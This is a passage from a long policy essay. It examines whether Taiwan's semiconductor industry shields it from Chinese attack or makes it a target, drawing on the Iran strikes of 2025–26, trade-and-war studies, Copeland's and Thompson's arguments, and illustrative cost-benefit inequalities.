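On 15 September, a month before the test, President Johnson and his senior advisers agreed that they would rather let it go ahead than attack without provocation. They left open a strike if war broke out for another reason, and decided to ask the Soviet ambassador about joint action, but nothing came of that either. China therefore kept its plants through the months before it had a nuclear weapon, when it was most vulnerable.

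### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and has no nuclear weapons. By June 2025 it had enrichment plants at Natanz and under a mountain at Fordow, and had just declared another at Isfahan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear plants, estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

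Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 but had no bomb that could reach the underground site at Fordow, according to *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The United States joined on 22 June and struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. At Fordow it used 12 of its heaviest conventional bombs, which weigh 13.6 tonnes each. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) gives their reported reach as 60 metres underground, while Fordow reportedly lay at least 80 metres deep. The crews therefore aimed at a ventilation shaft and dropped the bombs in pairs, the second into the crater of the first, so that the blast travelled down the shaft into the centrifuge hall. At Isfahan, cruise missiles hit the tunnel entrances.

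The June 2025 strikes destroyed most of Iran's centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that tracks nuclear programmes, counted nearly 22,000 destroyed, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The institute's president, David Albright, said in its damage report that Iran's centrifuge programme was "effectively destroyed" but that surviving parts could still be used to make weapon-grade uranium (Jewish Insider, 2025). Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it kept in storage, because the IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make them since February 2021.

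Most of the uranium probably also survived. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that a bomb could technically use it even at 60% enrichment. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reports the institute's estimate that 265 to 287 kg is under the mountain at Isfahan, up to 80 kg is at Fordow, and the rest is at Natanz. The Fordow figure is unconfirmed.

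The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and fought until a ceasefire in early April. The attacks damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and wrecked a heavy water plant at Khondab, but added little to the damage at the enrichment plants. An institute analysis reported by The Jerusalem Post found that the attackers had concentrated on sites for turning uranium into a weapon. The IAEA's first report after the war showed no major change in its assessment, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026).

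In 2020, after suspected Israeli sabotage of a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, Iran began building a tunnel complex 2 km away under Pickaxe Mountain, a granite peak. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) calls it a possible place to rebuild the centrifuge programme. CSIS analysts found more road activity there in 2026 than in any earlier year, and new concrete around the entrances. They doubted that the site could enrich uranium yet, and could not confirm an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into it. They thought that even the heaviest American bombs might not destroy it. When they wrote, using images up to 9 August, the United States had threatened to strike the site but had not done so.

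Negotiations have not led to the uranium's recovery. On 3 June, President Trump announced that Iran had agreed to let Americans help dig it out after the war, according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S., Iran to jointly dig out Iran's buried nuclear material* (2026). The two governments signed a memorandum that month, but by July the United States was escalating its strikes again. In November, Iran's security chief repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

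Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the agency's confidential report of 13 November, by which time Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The agency did not know exactly where the newly declared Isfahan plant was, or whether it held nuclear material. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Before the war the agency had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and afterwards it could account for none of it. The commandos at Vemork had destroyed the existing stock along with the machines. The strikes on Iran set back its ability to enrich more uranium, probably by years, but they also ended the inspections that had tracked the uranium it already had.

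### Does an arsenal protect the plant?

No publicly known attack has hit an enrichment plant in a state that had nuclear weapons at the time, but several states without them have had nuclear sites bombed. Besides the attacks on Iran, Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, and American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant, in 1991. This pattern looks like strong evidence that having nuclear weapons protects the plants, but there are other explanations.

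Attackers may lose their main reason to strike once a country has the bomb. Israel and the United States hit these sites to prevent a first weapon. The same attack would achieve much less after a successful test, because destroying a plant does not remove existing bombs. In 1969, during fighting on the Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. China had the bomb by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack. That is consistent with deterrence, but China had also escaped attack in 1964, when it had no arsenal. Its size, its army and the risk of a long war protected it in both years.

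An enrichment plant can be safe in a country without nuclear weapons. Nobody has attacked the plants in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan or Brazil. The United States protects the first three. It doesn't protect Brazil, but Brazil has no enemy that both fears its plant and could easily bomb it. Iran had two such enemies, both with nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons also fail to deter many attacks. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian long-range bombers of a type that can carry nuclear weapons. That same month Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities, even though Israel's enemies assume it has a nuclear arsenal, which it has never acknowledged. One strike hit the Weizmann Institute of Science in retaliation for Israeli attacks on Iranian research centres, according to *Assessing the Fallout of Israel-U.S. Strikes on Iran*, by the advocacy group NIAC. The attackers evidently did not expect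 a nuclear response. An arsenal probably protects a plant better against an army trying to seize it than against missiles or saboteurs, because a threat to use nuclear weapons is easier to believe when the state itself is in danger.

The strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran are a poor guide to what China might do in Taiwan, because China's aim would not be to prevent a bomb. Germany's 1940 invasion of Norway is a closer match. Germany mainly wanted naval bases and a secure supply of Swedish iron ore, and got the heavy water plant at Vemork along with the territory. Heavy water had only a handful of buyers then, so no government had a commercial reason to defend the plant. Israel and the United States bought nothing from Natanz, so they lost no supplies by bombing it. Taiwan's chip factories, by contrast, have customers all over the world, including in China.

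## The argument that chip factories protect Taiwan

The claim that these customers protect Taiwan goes back to Craig Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong who had edited an electronics trade magazine. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, written while the United States was considering missile defences for East Asia, Addison (2000) argued that Taiwan was already shielded by its computer hardware industry, which had become the third largest after those of the United States and Japan. He expected an attack to cut off supplies to companies such as IBM, Dell and Cisco and wipe trillions of dollars off share prices.

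Addison expected this to restrain China. He thought army officers might not see how the effects of losing one chip factory would spread through the computer industry, but that President Jiang Zemin must see it, because Jiang had trained as an engineer and run the electronics ministry, and his son was a partner in a chip factory in Shanghai. Addison also expected the United States to fight for its supply, as he thought it had fought for Kuwait's oil in 1991. When China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait in 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, and Addison read this partly as a warning not to disrupt the island's exports.

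In 2000 Addison called American intervention "highly probable". President George W. Bush then said that American forces would protect Taiwan. In May 2001 Addison called intervention "certain" in the Taipei Times (2001) and wrote that China's "hands are tied", even for a blockade. His book *Silicon Shield* came out later that year. Andy Grove of Intel soon described the shield as "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction", according to the Taipei Times (2009). Addison's shield covered the whole electronics industry, including the laptop makers Acer and Quanta, but later writers narrowed it to TSMC and its most advanced chips.

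### What Taiwan's leaders claim

President Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase in *Taiwan and the Fight for Democracy* (Tsai, 2021), an article in Foreign Affairs. She called the semiconductor industry a "silicon shield" with which Taiwan could protect "itself and others" from authoritarian attempts to disrupt supply chains. Her claim is weaker than Addison's because she did not write that chips would stop an invasion or bring the United States to Taiwan's defence. The phrase appears in a passage about Taiwan's usefulness to the world, while her passage on defence is about anti-ship missiles and army reserves.

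Other Taiwanese officials were even more careful. The economy ministry preferred to say that Taiwan held "an important position in the global supply chain", according to the Taipei Times (2022). Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in August 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" and cause economic turmoil on both sides. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that he saw TSMC's role in China's economy as a deterrent. A year later, he told The New York Times that chips would neither cause China to invade nor stop it. Joseph Wu, the foreign minister, used chips as a bargaining point in 2023, when he asked countries that wanted TSMC factories to think about Taiwan's situation too. Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan, reported both 2023 remarks.

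By late 2026 Taiwan was no longer relying on chips alone to deter Beijing. It was betting on a range of technology, from advanced chips to drone swarms, according to *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026). Some Taiwanese dislike the idea that chips protect the island. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that it makes Taiwan's partners look as if they care more about chips than about 23 million people, and makes the Taiwanese look like hostage-takers.

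### The premises

The silicon shield combines two arguments. The supply argument is about what China would lose:

1. China needs chips made in Taiwan.
2. A war would end the supply.
3. China's leaders would rather keep the supply than take the island.

The intervention argument is about what China would face:

1. The United States and other countries need the chips.
2. They would fight to keep them.
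3. Beijing expects them to.

Either argument can hold without the other, but neither holds if one of its premises is false.

The economists Yakovlev and Spleen use a formula that helps to place the chips. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, a study for a Japanese research institute, quotes it. In simplified form it is

net benefit of war = p × V − τ × b − O

where V is the value of what the attacker wants to capture and p is its chance of succeeding, taken as its share of the two sides' combined forces. The attacker's trade with the victim is b, and O covers all other costs. The factor τ runs from near 0, for a country that trades with many partners, to 1, for a country that trades with only one.

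In the supply argument, the chips are part of b, the trade that China would lose. The intervention argument concerns p, because American forces fighting on Taiwan's side would reduce China's share of the total. But a factory that kept working after its capture would count toward V and make war more attractive. The formula also makes China's loss look small. China trades with almost every country, so its τ is low, which amounts to assuming that it could easily buy elsewhere what it now buys from Taiwan. That is true of most goods, but no other company could replace TSMC's best chips at the same volume.

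### ASML's machines as the deterrent

*The Chain of Peace* (2026), by Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten, political scientists at the universities of Rochester and Twente, addresses both problems. They accept that if TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a good reason to invade. Imperial Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War because it could use the oil. But TSMC's factories depend on ASML's EUV machines, which need optics from Zeiss and light sources from TRUMPF, both German companies. TSMC also needs chemicals from Japan, and its customers design their chips with mostly American software. An invader could capture the factories but not these suppliers.

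Pham and Scholten call this the "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields. They think the type of goods matters more than the amount of trade. In their view, a country that exports $1 billion of lithography optics nobody else can make is better protected than one that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel.

Their revision removes a reason to invade, because dependence on foreign inputs takes the factories out of V, but it is less clear that it adds a reason not to. It does so only if war would make China lose something it has now. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China, so a wartime ban on them would take nothing from China's own factories. China would still lose older machines, design software and Taiwanese chips. Beijing has claimed the island since 1949, and TSMC was founded in 1987, so the factories cannot be the original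 motive.

Pham and Scholten tested the general idea in a peer-reviewed study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). They examined all international crises to see which escalated, using qualitative comparative analysis. In this method, researchers code each case for conditions, such as heavy trade or shared production chains, and look for combinations that go with an outcome. Pham and Scholten concluded that shared production chains are on the whole pacifying, and that moving production home can unintentionally undermine peace. A case study of Taipei, Beijing and Washington illustrates how this could work.

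The study is better evidence for the general claim than for Taiwan. Qualitative comparative analysis finds patterns of conditions but does not measure how much each one lowers the risk. A study of crises also leaves out countries whose trade prevented any crisis, so it may miss some of the effect. There are few past cases like ASML, since chipmakers have used EUV machines in volume only since about 2019. The Taiwan case cannot test the theory either, because many other explanations fit the fact that no war has happened there.

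Pham and Scholten expect the effect to be strongest against a full invasion and weaker against a blockade or other pressure. Their advice to preserve trade ties assumes that the risk of war is spread over many years. They concede that someone who expected an attack soon might reasonably prefer to keep China's technology behind for now.

### Does trade lower the risk of war?

There is much more evidence on trade in general, but it is hard to interpret, because friendly countries trade more and wars reduce trade. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026, *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*) studied pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014. To find growth in trade that politics had not caused, they used the falling price of air freight, which increased trade most between countries with a long sea route and a short flight. Ships from Lithuania to Iraq travel 14,000 km, while the air route is under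 3,000 km. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aircraft made little difference to trade between them.

Doubling trade between two countries in this way lowered the probability of armed conflict between them by roughly 30%. Christopher Meissner, a co-author of the study, gives this figure with Philip Luck in CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*. The researchers got a similar result for 1985, when the Soviet Union opened its airspace and shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. The effects were largest in East and Southeast Asia, and China was among the countries whose risk fell most.

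The 30% reduction is relative to a risk that is usually tiny. Ito's data for 1976 to 2014 contain about 267,000 observations, each recording whether one country got into a dispute with another in a given year. Only 1,178 of them, or 0.44%, record a dispute, and a 30% cut would lower that to about 0.31%. Ninety of the disputes were wars, and the rest ranged from alerts and threats to smaller clashes. Nobody has a comparable starting figure for China and Taiwan, but their risk must be far above the average for all pairs of countries.

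The estimate also comes from country pairs unlike Taiwan and China. The two are so close that aircraft shortened the route between them even less than the one between Germany and Norway, and for most of the period Taiwan banned direct flights and shipping to the mainland. The aviation data therefore provide very little evidence about how trade affects the risk of conflict between them. They also combine all trade, so they cannot show whether a chip that only one company can make deters more than furniture of the same value.

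Ito's results are less encouraging for Taiwan, because he found that trade goes with fewer disputes mainly between democracies. His coefficients imply that the link between a democracy and an authoritarian state, such as Taiwan and China, is only about a quarter as strong as between two democracies. He suggests that voters can punish a government for fighting an important trading partner, a risk the Chinese Communist Party does not run. When he instead measured supply chains, by how far countries use each other's parts in their exports, the link for mixed pairs was nearly 60% as strong as for two democracies. That fits Pham and Scholten's view that shared production restrains governments more than ordinary trade does. Ito's figures are correlations, though, because the method he took from an earlier study to isolate the effect of trade did not work.

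Taiwan's experience shows that trade does not prevent threats. Tsai's article describes Chinese military aircraft entering Taiwan's air defence zone almost daily from 2020, when the world depended on TSMC more than ever. Trade may still have helped prevent war. The general studies make that more plausible, but they cannot be used to estimate how much it helped.

### Copeland and the chips China expects to get

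Dale Copeland of the University of Virginia has a different objection. His trade-expectations theory holds that leaders care more about the trade they expect than the trade they have now. A dependent country that expects its supplies to continue has good reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to be cut off may attack while it is still strong enough. His main example is Japan, which went to war with the United States in 1941 after the Americans stopped selling it oil. In the formula, b would become the trade the attacker expects to keep if it does not attack. If that is zero, the attacker loses no trade by going to war.

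Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, wrote that China relied on Taiwan for more than 90% of its high-tech chips, and that a threat to cut them off could lead Beijing to take the island at once. In June 2022 a prominent Chinese economist said that China should seize Taiwan's chip factories if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Copeland advised the American government to assure China that it would keep getting the chips, though not the machines to make them.

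He also had evidence that China's dependence affected its behaviour. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles near the island and banned imports of some of its farm products, but not its chips. This is some of the most direct support for the premise that China needs those chips, but it only shows restraint in choosing sanctions, which is much easier than giving up a claim to territory.

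Two months after Copeland's article, the United States did the opposite of what he advised and restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, using the foreign direct product rule to cover those that TSMC makes in Taiwan. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2022) warned that cutting China off completely could leave it "with nothing to lose by invading". Pham and Scholten similarly argue that export controls force China to replace foreign suppliers in peacetime, so a war that cut them off would hurt China less.

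Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) reach a similar result in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, using a mathematical model of trade and diplomacy between the United States and China. If the two countries trade less, the United States may need to make fewer concessions to keep the peace. But both countries then have less to lose from a war, so a dispute is more likely to escalate.

China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since the controls began, but this does not refute Copeland, because the cut-off was never complete. Domino Theory reported in 2024 that Taiwan still supplied about 36% of China's chip imports, and iPhones assembled in China contain TSMC processors. American policy has also wavered. In January 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, case by case, and it has since cleared the chip for about ten Chinese companies. The Taiwanese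 experts Domino Theory interviewed generally thought the supply argument was outdated. That goes too far, because China still buys many other chips from Taiwan, even though it has lost reliable access to the best AI processors.

China may also have reason to wait. Copeland's theory predicts that a country will go to war when it expects to decline, but China is investing heavily in making its own chips. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not build a working EUV machine before 2030. If Beijing expects to catch up in the 2030s, it has little reason to fight over chips now, but it would have less to lose from a war later. Japan in 1941 could not expect to replace American oil with domestic production, and it could use the oil fields it captured.

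### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine looks like a clear case of trade failing to deter war. Oil and gas exports brought in more than half of the Russian government's revenue, and Europe was its main customer for gas. Pham and Scholten answer that Russia could sell its energy elsewhere, and that it did so without great disruption. China could not replace its supply of advanced chips in the same way.

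The roles are also reversed. Russia was the seller, and Copeland thinks Europe's dependence encouraged the attack. The European Union bought about 40% of its natural gas from Russia and kept buying after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, so Vladimir Putin expected little resistance. In Taiwan's case, the possible attacker is a buyer and the threatened country is the supplier. Russia's invasion is therefore weak evidence against the supply argument. It is stronger evidence against the intervention argument, because governments that need a product may choose to get along with whoever controls it. If China took Taiwan and could keep the factories running, their customers would face that choice.

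The war in Ukraine also casts doubt on the premise that war would end the chip supply. Russian gas crossed Ukraine to European customers until January 2025, almost three years into the fighting. According to *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, from the MIT Security Studies Program, opposing sides kept trading in most great-power wars since 1854, when Russia went on selling Britain raw materials during the Crimean War. But gas can keep flowing as long as neither side destroys the pipeline, while TSMC's main factories need constant deliveries from abroad and stand 12 km from the coast, close to beaches where Chinese troops might land. An invasion would almost certainly stop production. A quarantine might not, since Chinese customs officers could decide which cargoes to let through.

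### Would the United States fight for chips?

American advocates of the intervention argument put it strongly. *The Future of Taiwan* (2021), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, is subtitled "Semiconductors Alone Make the Island's Continued Freedom Crucial to the United States". The United States clearly needs the chips, but it is much less certain that this need would lead it to war.

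In 1861 the Confederacy, which grew about three-quarters of the world's cotton, made a similar bet that Britain and France would intervene on its side rather than lose their supply. Ketagalan Media (2026) uses the example as a warning to Taiwan. British mills closed and many workers lost their jobs, but manufacturers used their stocks and then bought cotton from Egypt and India, and neither government entered the war. Chip buyers would find it harder to hold out, because new factories take years to build and stockpiled AI chips would soon be out of date. The case still shows that a government can accept severe economic damage to stay out of someone else's war, and a war over Taiwan would be against China, which has nuclear weapons.

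In Addison's own example, Kuwait, oil brought in the American army but did not deter Saddam Hussein from invading. Saddam had concluded, as Addison wrote in 2001, that Western countries would not interfere. Oil is also easier to recover after a war than chip factories would be. Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of wells as they left Kuwait, but the oil was still in the ground, and Kuwait restored its production within about two years. A war over Taiwan would probably ruin the factories, and the United States would then need another reason to fight.

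The United States has had reasons other than chips to defend Taiwan. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, when the island mainly exported sugar and rice. Chien-Huei Wu, a researcher at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, told Domino Theory that the American interest lies in global leadership and in Japan, an ally that China would confront directly if it controlled Taiwan. If Wu is right, Beijing would have to expect American intervention even without TSMC, and chips would add little to that expectation.

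Others think that chips have already brought Taiwan more help. Kristy Hsu of the Chung-hua Institution, a research centre in Taipei, said most Taiwanese credit chips for the growing support from the United States, Japan and Europe. Domino Theory counted at least 41 notices of arms sales to Taiwan sent to the US Congress between 2017, when talks on TSMC's Arizona factory began, and 2024, compared with 27 in the previous decade. But relations between the United States and China worsened sharply over the same years, which would have increased arms sales anyway. Arms sales also do not commit American troops to fight, and the intervention argument depends on Beijing expecting them to.

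## The arguments that they endanger Taiwan or make no difference

In the silicon shield argument, Taiwan's chip factories are among the things China would lose in a war. But the factories also supply the United States, China's main rival in AI, so Beijing might gain something by destroying them. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who has lived in Taipei on and off for more than twenty years, has worried about this since 2020, when the United States barred the Chinese company Huawei from using TSMC. He wrote that year that cutting China off from TSMC would weaken the factories' value as a deterrent.

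### Thompson's argument

Three weeks after the American controls of October 2022, which covered chipmaking tools as well as AI chips, Thompson asked in Stratechery's *Chips and China* what use TSMC would be to China if China could no longer buy its best chips. He also worried about the older chips used in cars and household appliances. TSMC still makes many of these in factories it paid for long ago, so American companies have little reason to build new ones. China was building its own anyway. In 2019 it had 23% of the oldest types, above 45 nanometres, while the United States had 9%, and Thompson estimated that China's share had passed 35% by 2022. If TSMC were gone, China would still have basic chips and the United States would be severely short of them. Thompson still doubted there would be a war, because the American and Chinese economies were so interdependent that it would ruin both.

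AI made him more worried. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published on Stratechery in February 2025, he argued that American AI companies depended completely on TSMC while Chinese companies were learning to do without it. SMIC, China's largest foundry, was making AI chips for Huawei, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced models that competed with American ones and used computing power very efficiently.

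He thought this could also change Beijing's timing. China's army and industry had been gaining on America's for years, so China had good reason to wait. But if the United States was about to develop AI that mattered in war, and China could not get the chips to do the same, China might lose its advantage by waiting. It would then be prudent to move against Taiwan early, while American AI still depended on the island's factories.

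Thompson took up the comparison with nuclear weapons in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, in January 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had just told Bloomberg that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson saw an important difference in how exposed the plants were to attack. During the four years when only the United States had the bomb, it made its bomb material at home, out of the Soviet Union's practical reach. But AI depends on plants in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion. He concluded that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC.

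Thompson would therefore let Chinese companies, including Huawei, order chips from TSMC and buy Nvidia's best processors, but stop them buying the tools to make their own chips. China would then depend on Taiwan again and would lose more by attacking it. Copeland recommended much the same in 2022. Thompson admits that this would help Chinese AI and give Chinese toolmakers more reason to replace foreign suppliers. He calls some of his ideas "downright dangerous" but thinks there are no good solutions.

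### When a strike would pay

An inequality makes the argument more exact. From Beijing's point of view, destroying the factories pays if

p × G > L + R

where p is the chance that the American lead in AI would otherwise become irreversible, and G is what preventing that is worth to Beijing. L is China's loss of Taiwanese chips, and R is the cost of retaliation, both military and economic. Export controls lower L, because China cannot lose chips that it isn't getting. If they also widen the American lead, as they are supposed to, they raise p. Both changes make a strike more attractive.

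Nobody can measure these quantities, and the numbers in the table are only illustrative. G is 100 in every case, and the other amounts use the same scale.

| Case | p | p × G | L | R | L + R | Does a strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China buys Taiwanese chips freely, and the American lead is small | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 40 | No |
| Controls cut China off, and the lead is growing | 0.20 | 20 | 2 | 30 | 32 | No |
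| Controls cut China off, and the lead is nearly decisive | 0.50 | 50 | 2 | 30 | 32 | Yes |

In the first case, losing the chips would be enough to deter China even if nobody retaliated, because 5 is less than 10. In the second, losing the chips would not be enough, but adding the threat of retaliation prevents a strike. The threat makes this difference whenever p × G is larger than L but smaller than L + R. In the third case, the gain is so large that China strikes despite losing the chips and facing retaliation.

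Thompson's remedy would raise L from 2 back to 10. With these numbers, the chance of an irreversible American lead above which a strike becomes worthwhile for China would rise from 32% to 40%. That would not be enough in the third case, where the gain of 50 would still exceed the cost of 40. The remedy would work there only if China used the chips to keep up in AI, which would lower p. At a p of 0.20, the gain would be 20 against a cost of 40. Most of Taiwan's added safety would then come from China's progress in AI, and the United States would have to give up the lead that the controls exist to protect.

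The inequality also assumes that a strike would work. American companies would keep the chips already in their data centres, and Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona factory could make some more. If a strike had only an even chance of preventing an irreversible lead, the gain in the third case would be 25, and the strike would no longer be worthwhile. Robert Johnson raised a similar doubt in 1964, when he advised against attacking China's nuclear plants.

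Aidan Powers-Riggs and Sam Bresnick, researchers at two Washington institutes, think the timing matters too. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025), they judged that the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Destroying the factories would achieve less once it did, so a Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI would have reason to act before then. They add that an invasion could serve two aims, unification and catching up in AI. A strike that was not worthwhile for the sake of AI alone could therefore be worthwhile as part of a war to gain Taiwan.

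### How much would an American lead be worth?

Many disagreements about Thompson's argument are about p and G. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that G is large. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does a broad range of tasks at least as well as people, could not assure the United States that a first strike would destroy all of China's nuclear weapons. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and China could use decoys or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Since China could still threaten nuclear retaliation, the United States could not conquer it or force it to give way on vital matters. If that halved G to 50, the gain in the third case would again be 25, too little to make a strike worthwhile.

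But Beijing's decision depends on what its leaders believe. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, lists chip foundries among the possible targets of an attack meant to stop a rival's AI programme. He argues that leaders might attack because they feared a decisive American advantage, even if such an advantage was impossible. He also thinks they might not want to interfere, since China could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copy the results and put them to use faster. Under that strategy, China would gain more from spying on American AI companies than from destroying their suppliers.

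Mueller's chapter also bears on R. Everyone would know who had fired missiles at TSMC, but sabotage or a cyberattack might be hard to trace, and an attacker who expects to remain unidentified is hard to deter with threats. Covert attacks would therefore expose China to less retaliation, though they would probably do less lasting damage.

The doctrine of mutual assured AI malfunction assumes much more about what China would fear. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability) breaks the doctrine into steps. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence, so it sabotages the American effort, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The first step makes p × G enormous, and the last makes R small. If Beijing doubts that the United States would back down, R includes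 the risk of nuclear war, and China could still be deterred.

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) concluded from three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They thought a state was more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. Thompson fears the second kind of war.

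### The case for keeping the controls

Supporters of chip controls reply that China was going to reduce its dependence on foreign chips anyway. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, said in an interview republished by Tufts University, where he teaches, that Xi Jinping and other leaders had stated this goal repeatedly since at least 2014, eight years before the broad controls. If so, the controls did not create China's drive for self-sufficiency, though they may have sped it up. But if China's dependence falls with or without controls, the silicon shield still weakens, because L falls too.

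It also isn't clear that China would accept the offer Thompson proposes. Sherry Hsiao (2026), in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to bar companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. Thompson expected Huawei to choose TSMC's better chips if it could, even though its founder said it didn't need them. He may be right about Huawei, but a government that wants independence can overrule its companies. If the rule comes into force, the offer would do little to restore China's dependence on TSMC, although Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's processors.

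Another objection is that better chips would make China more dangerous to Taiwan. Fearon thinks the first state to get AGI could use it to find targets much faster and more accurately, for example in a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He expects such technology to favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to cross open ground, or in this case a strait. But Thompson's remedy would give China more computing power for its army as well as its companies. His inequality leaves this out, because it covers only a strike on the factories.

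There is some evidence that the controls do slow Chinese AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote the head of Huawei's cloud business, who acknowledged in 2024 that China had limited computing power. They also report that DeepSeek had to delay a model because it lacked chips. But ICLE, an American law and economics centre, reports that DeepSeek worked around its chips' limits by reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each one to manage communication with other chips.

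Hsiao writes that people generally measure the American lead in months, and that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, seemed to narrow it. A lead of a few months does not look irreversible, so p is probably small at present and Thompson's third case is still hypothetical. Such a short lead gives Thompson less reason to fear a desperate China, but it also leaves supporters of the controls with less success to point to.

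### Would the chips draw the United States into a war?

While Thompson worries about what the factories might tempt China to do, Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on China's military, worries about what the United States might do. In November 2026, TSMC was investing about $250 billion in ten American factories. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, welcomes the factories but thinks the investment may come to look like a large bribe, meant to make the United States feel obliged to defend Taiwan. He sees the Taiwanese government's message that the island is "indispensable" to American security as part of the same effort. He thinks protecting TSMC's factories cannot justify a war with a highly motivated nuclear power close to its own coast.

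For now, the more American industry relies on TSMC's factories in Arizona, the more it has to lose from a war that stops work in Taiwan. Goldstein accepts that in theory the factories should make America less dependent on Taiwan. But TSMC's headquarters and research are in Taiwan, and when Thompson wrote in January 2026, chips made in Arizona still had to go back there for packaging.

Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank where Goldstein has led work on Asia, set out a fuller version of the case in 2022. Like Pham and Scholten, it thought the factories' dependence on foreign supplies made them a poor reason for China to invade. But it also thought the chips did little to deter China, which would accept enormous economic costs if it believed it was about to lose Taiwan for good. It argued that a war with China would be far worse for the United States than losing the chips, and that a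 larger American military build-up might even convince Beijing that its chances were getting worse and it should attack soon. The think tank preferred easing tensions and using the time to find other sources of chips. It added that the silicon shield also endangered Taiwan less directly, because Taiwan had trusted in it and so had probably spent too little on defence.

This argument is strongest once a war has begun. An invasion would almost certainly stop production, so the United States would lose the chips whether or not it fought. If it fought, it would also lose ships and soldiers and risk nuclear war.

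The argument is weaker before a war, when a threat to intervene is meant to prevent one. Benard and Feith's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* takes the opposite view from Goldstein and describes the island as the centre of the world's most important set of technologies. If Beijing believes that the United States will fight for that reason, it may never attack, and the United States may keep the chips. If Beijing attacks anyway, the United States has to either fight a war it might have preferred to avoid or abandon its threat. Goldstein worries that the chips make the United States more likely to fight.

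His advice also affects Thompson's inequality. In the second illustrative case, China gained 20 from a strike, and only an R of 30 deterred it. If Beijing became convinced that the United States would respond only with sanctions, and R fell to 10, China's total loss would be 12, less than its gain. Defense Priorities could answer that easing tensions would also lower p × G, because China would fear an American lead less if it felt less threatened. Which effect is larger depends on whether Beijing sees American restraint as reassurance or as weakness, and the record does not show which.

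### Sacks and an older quarrel

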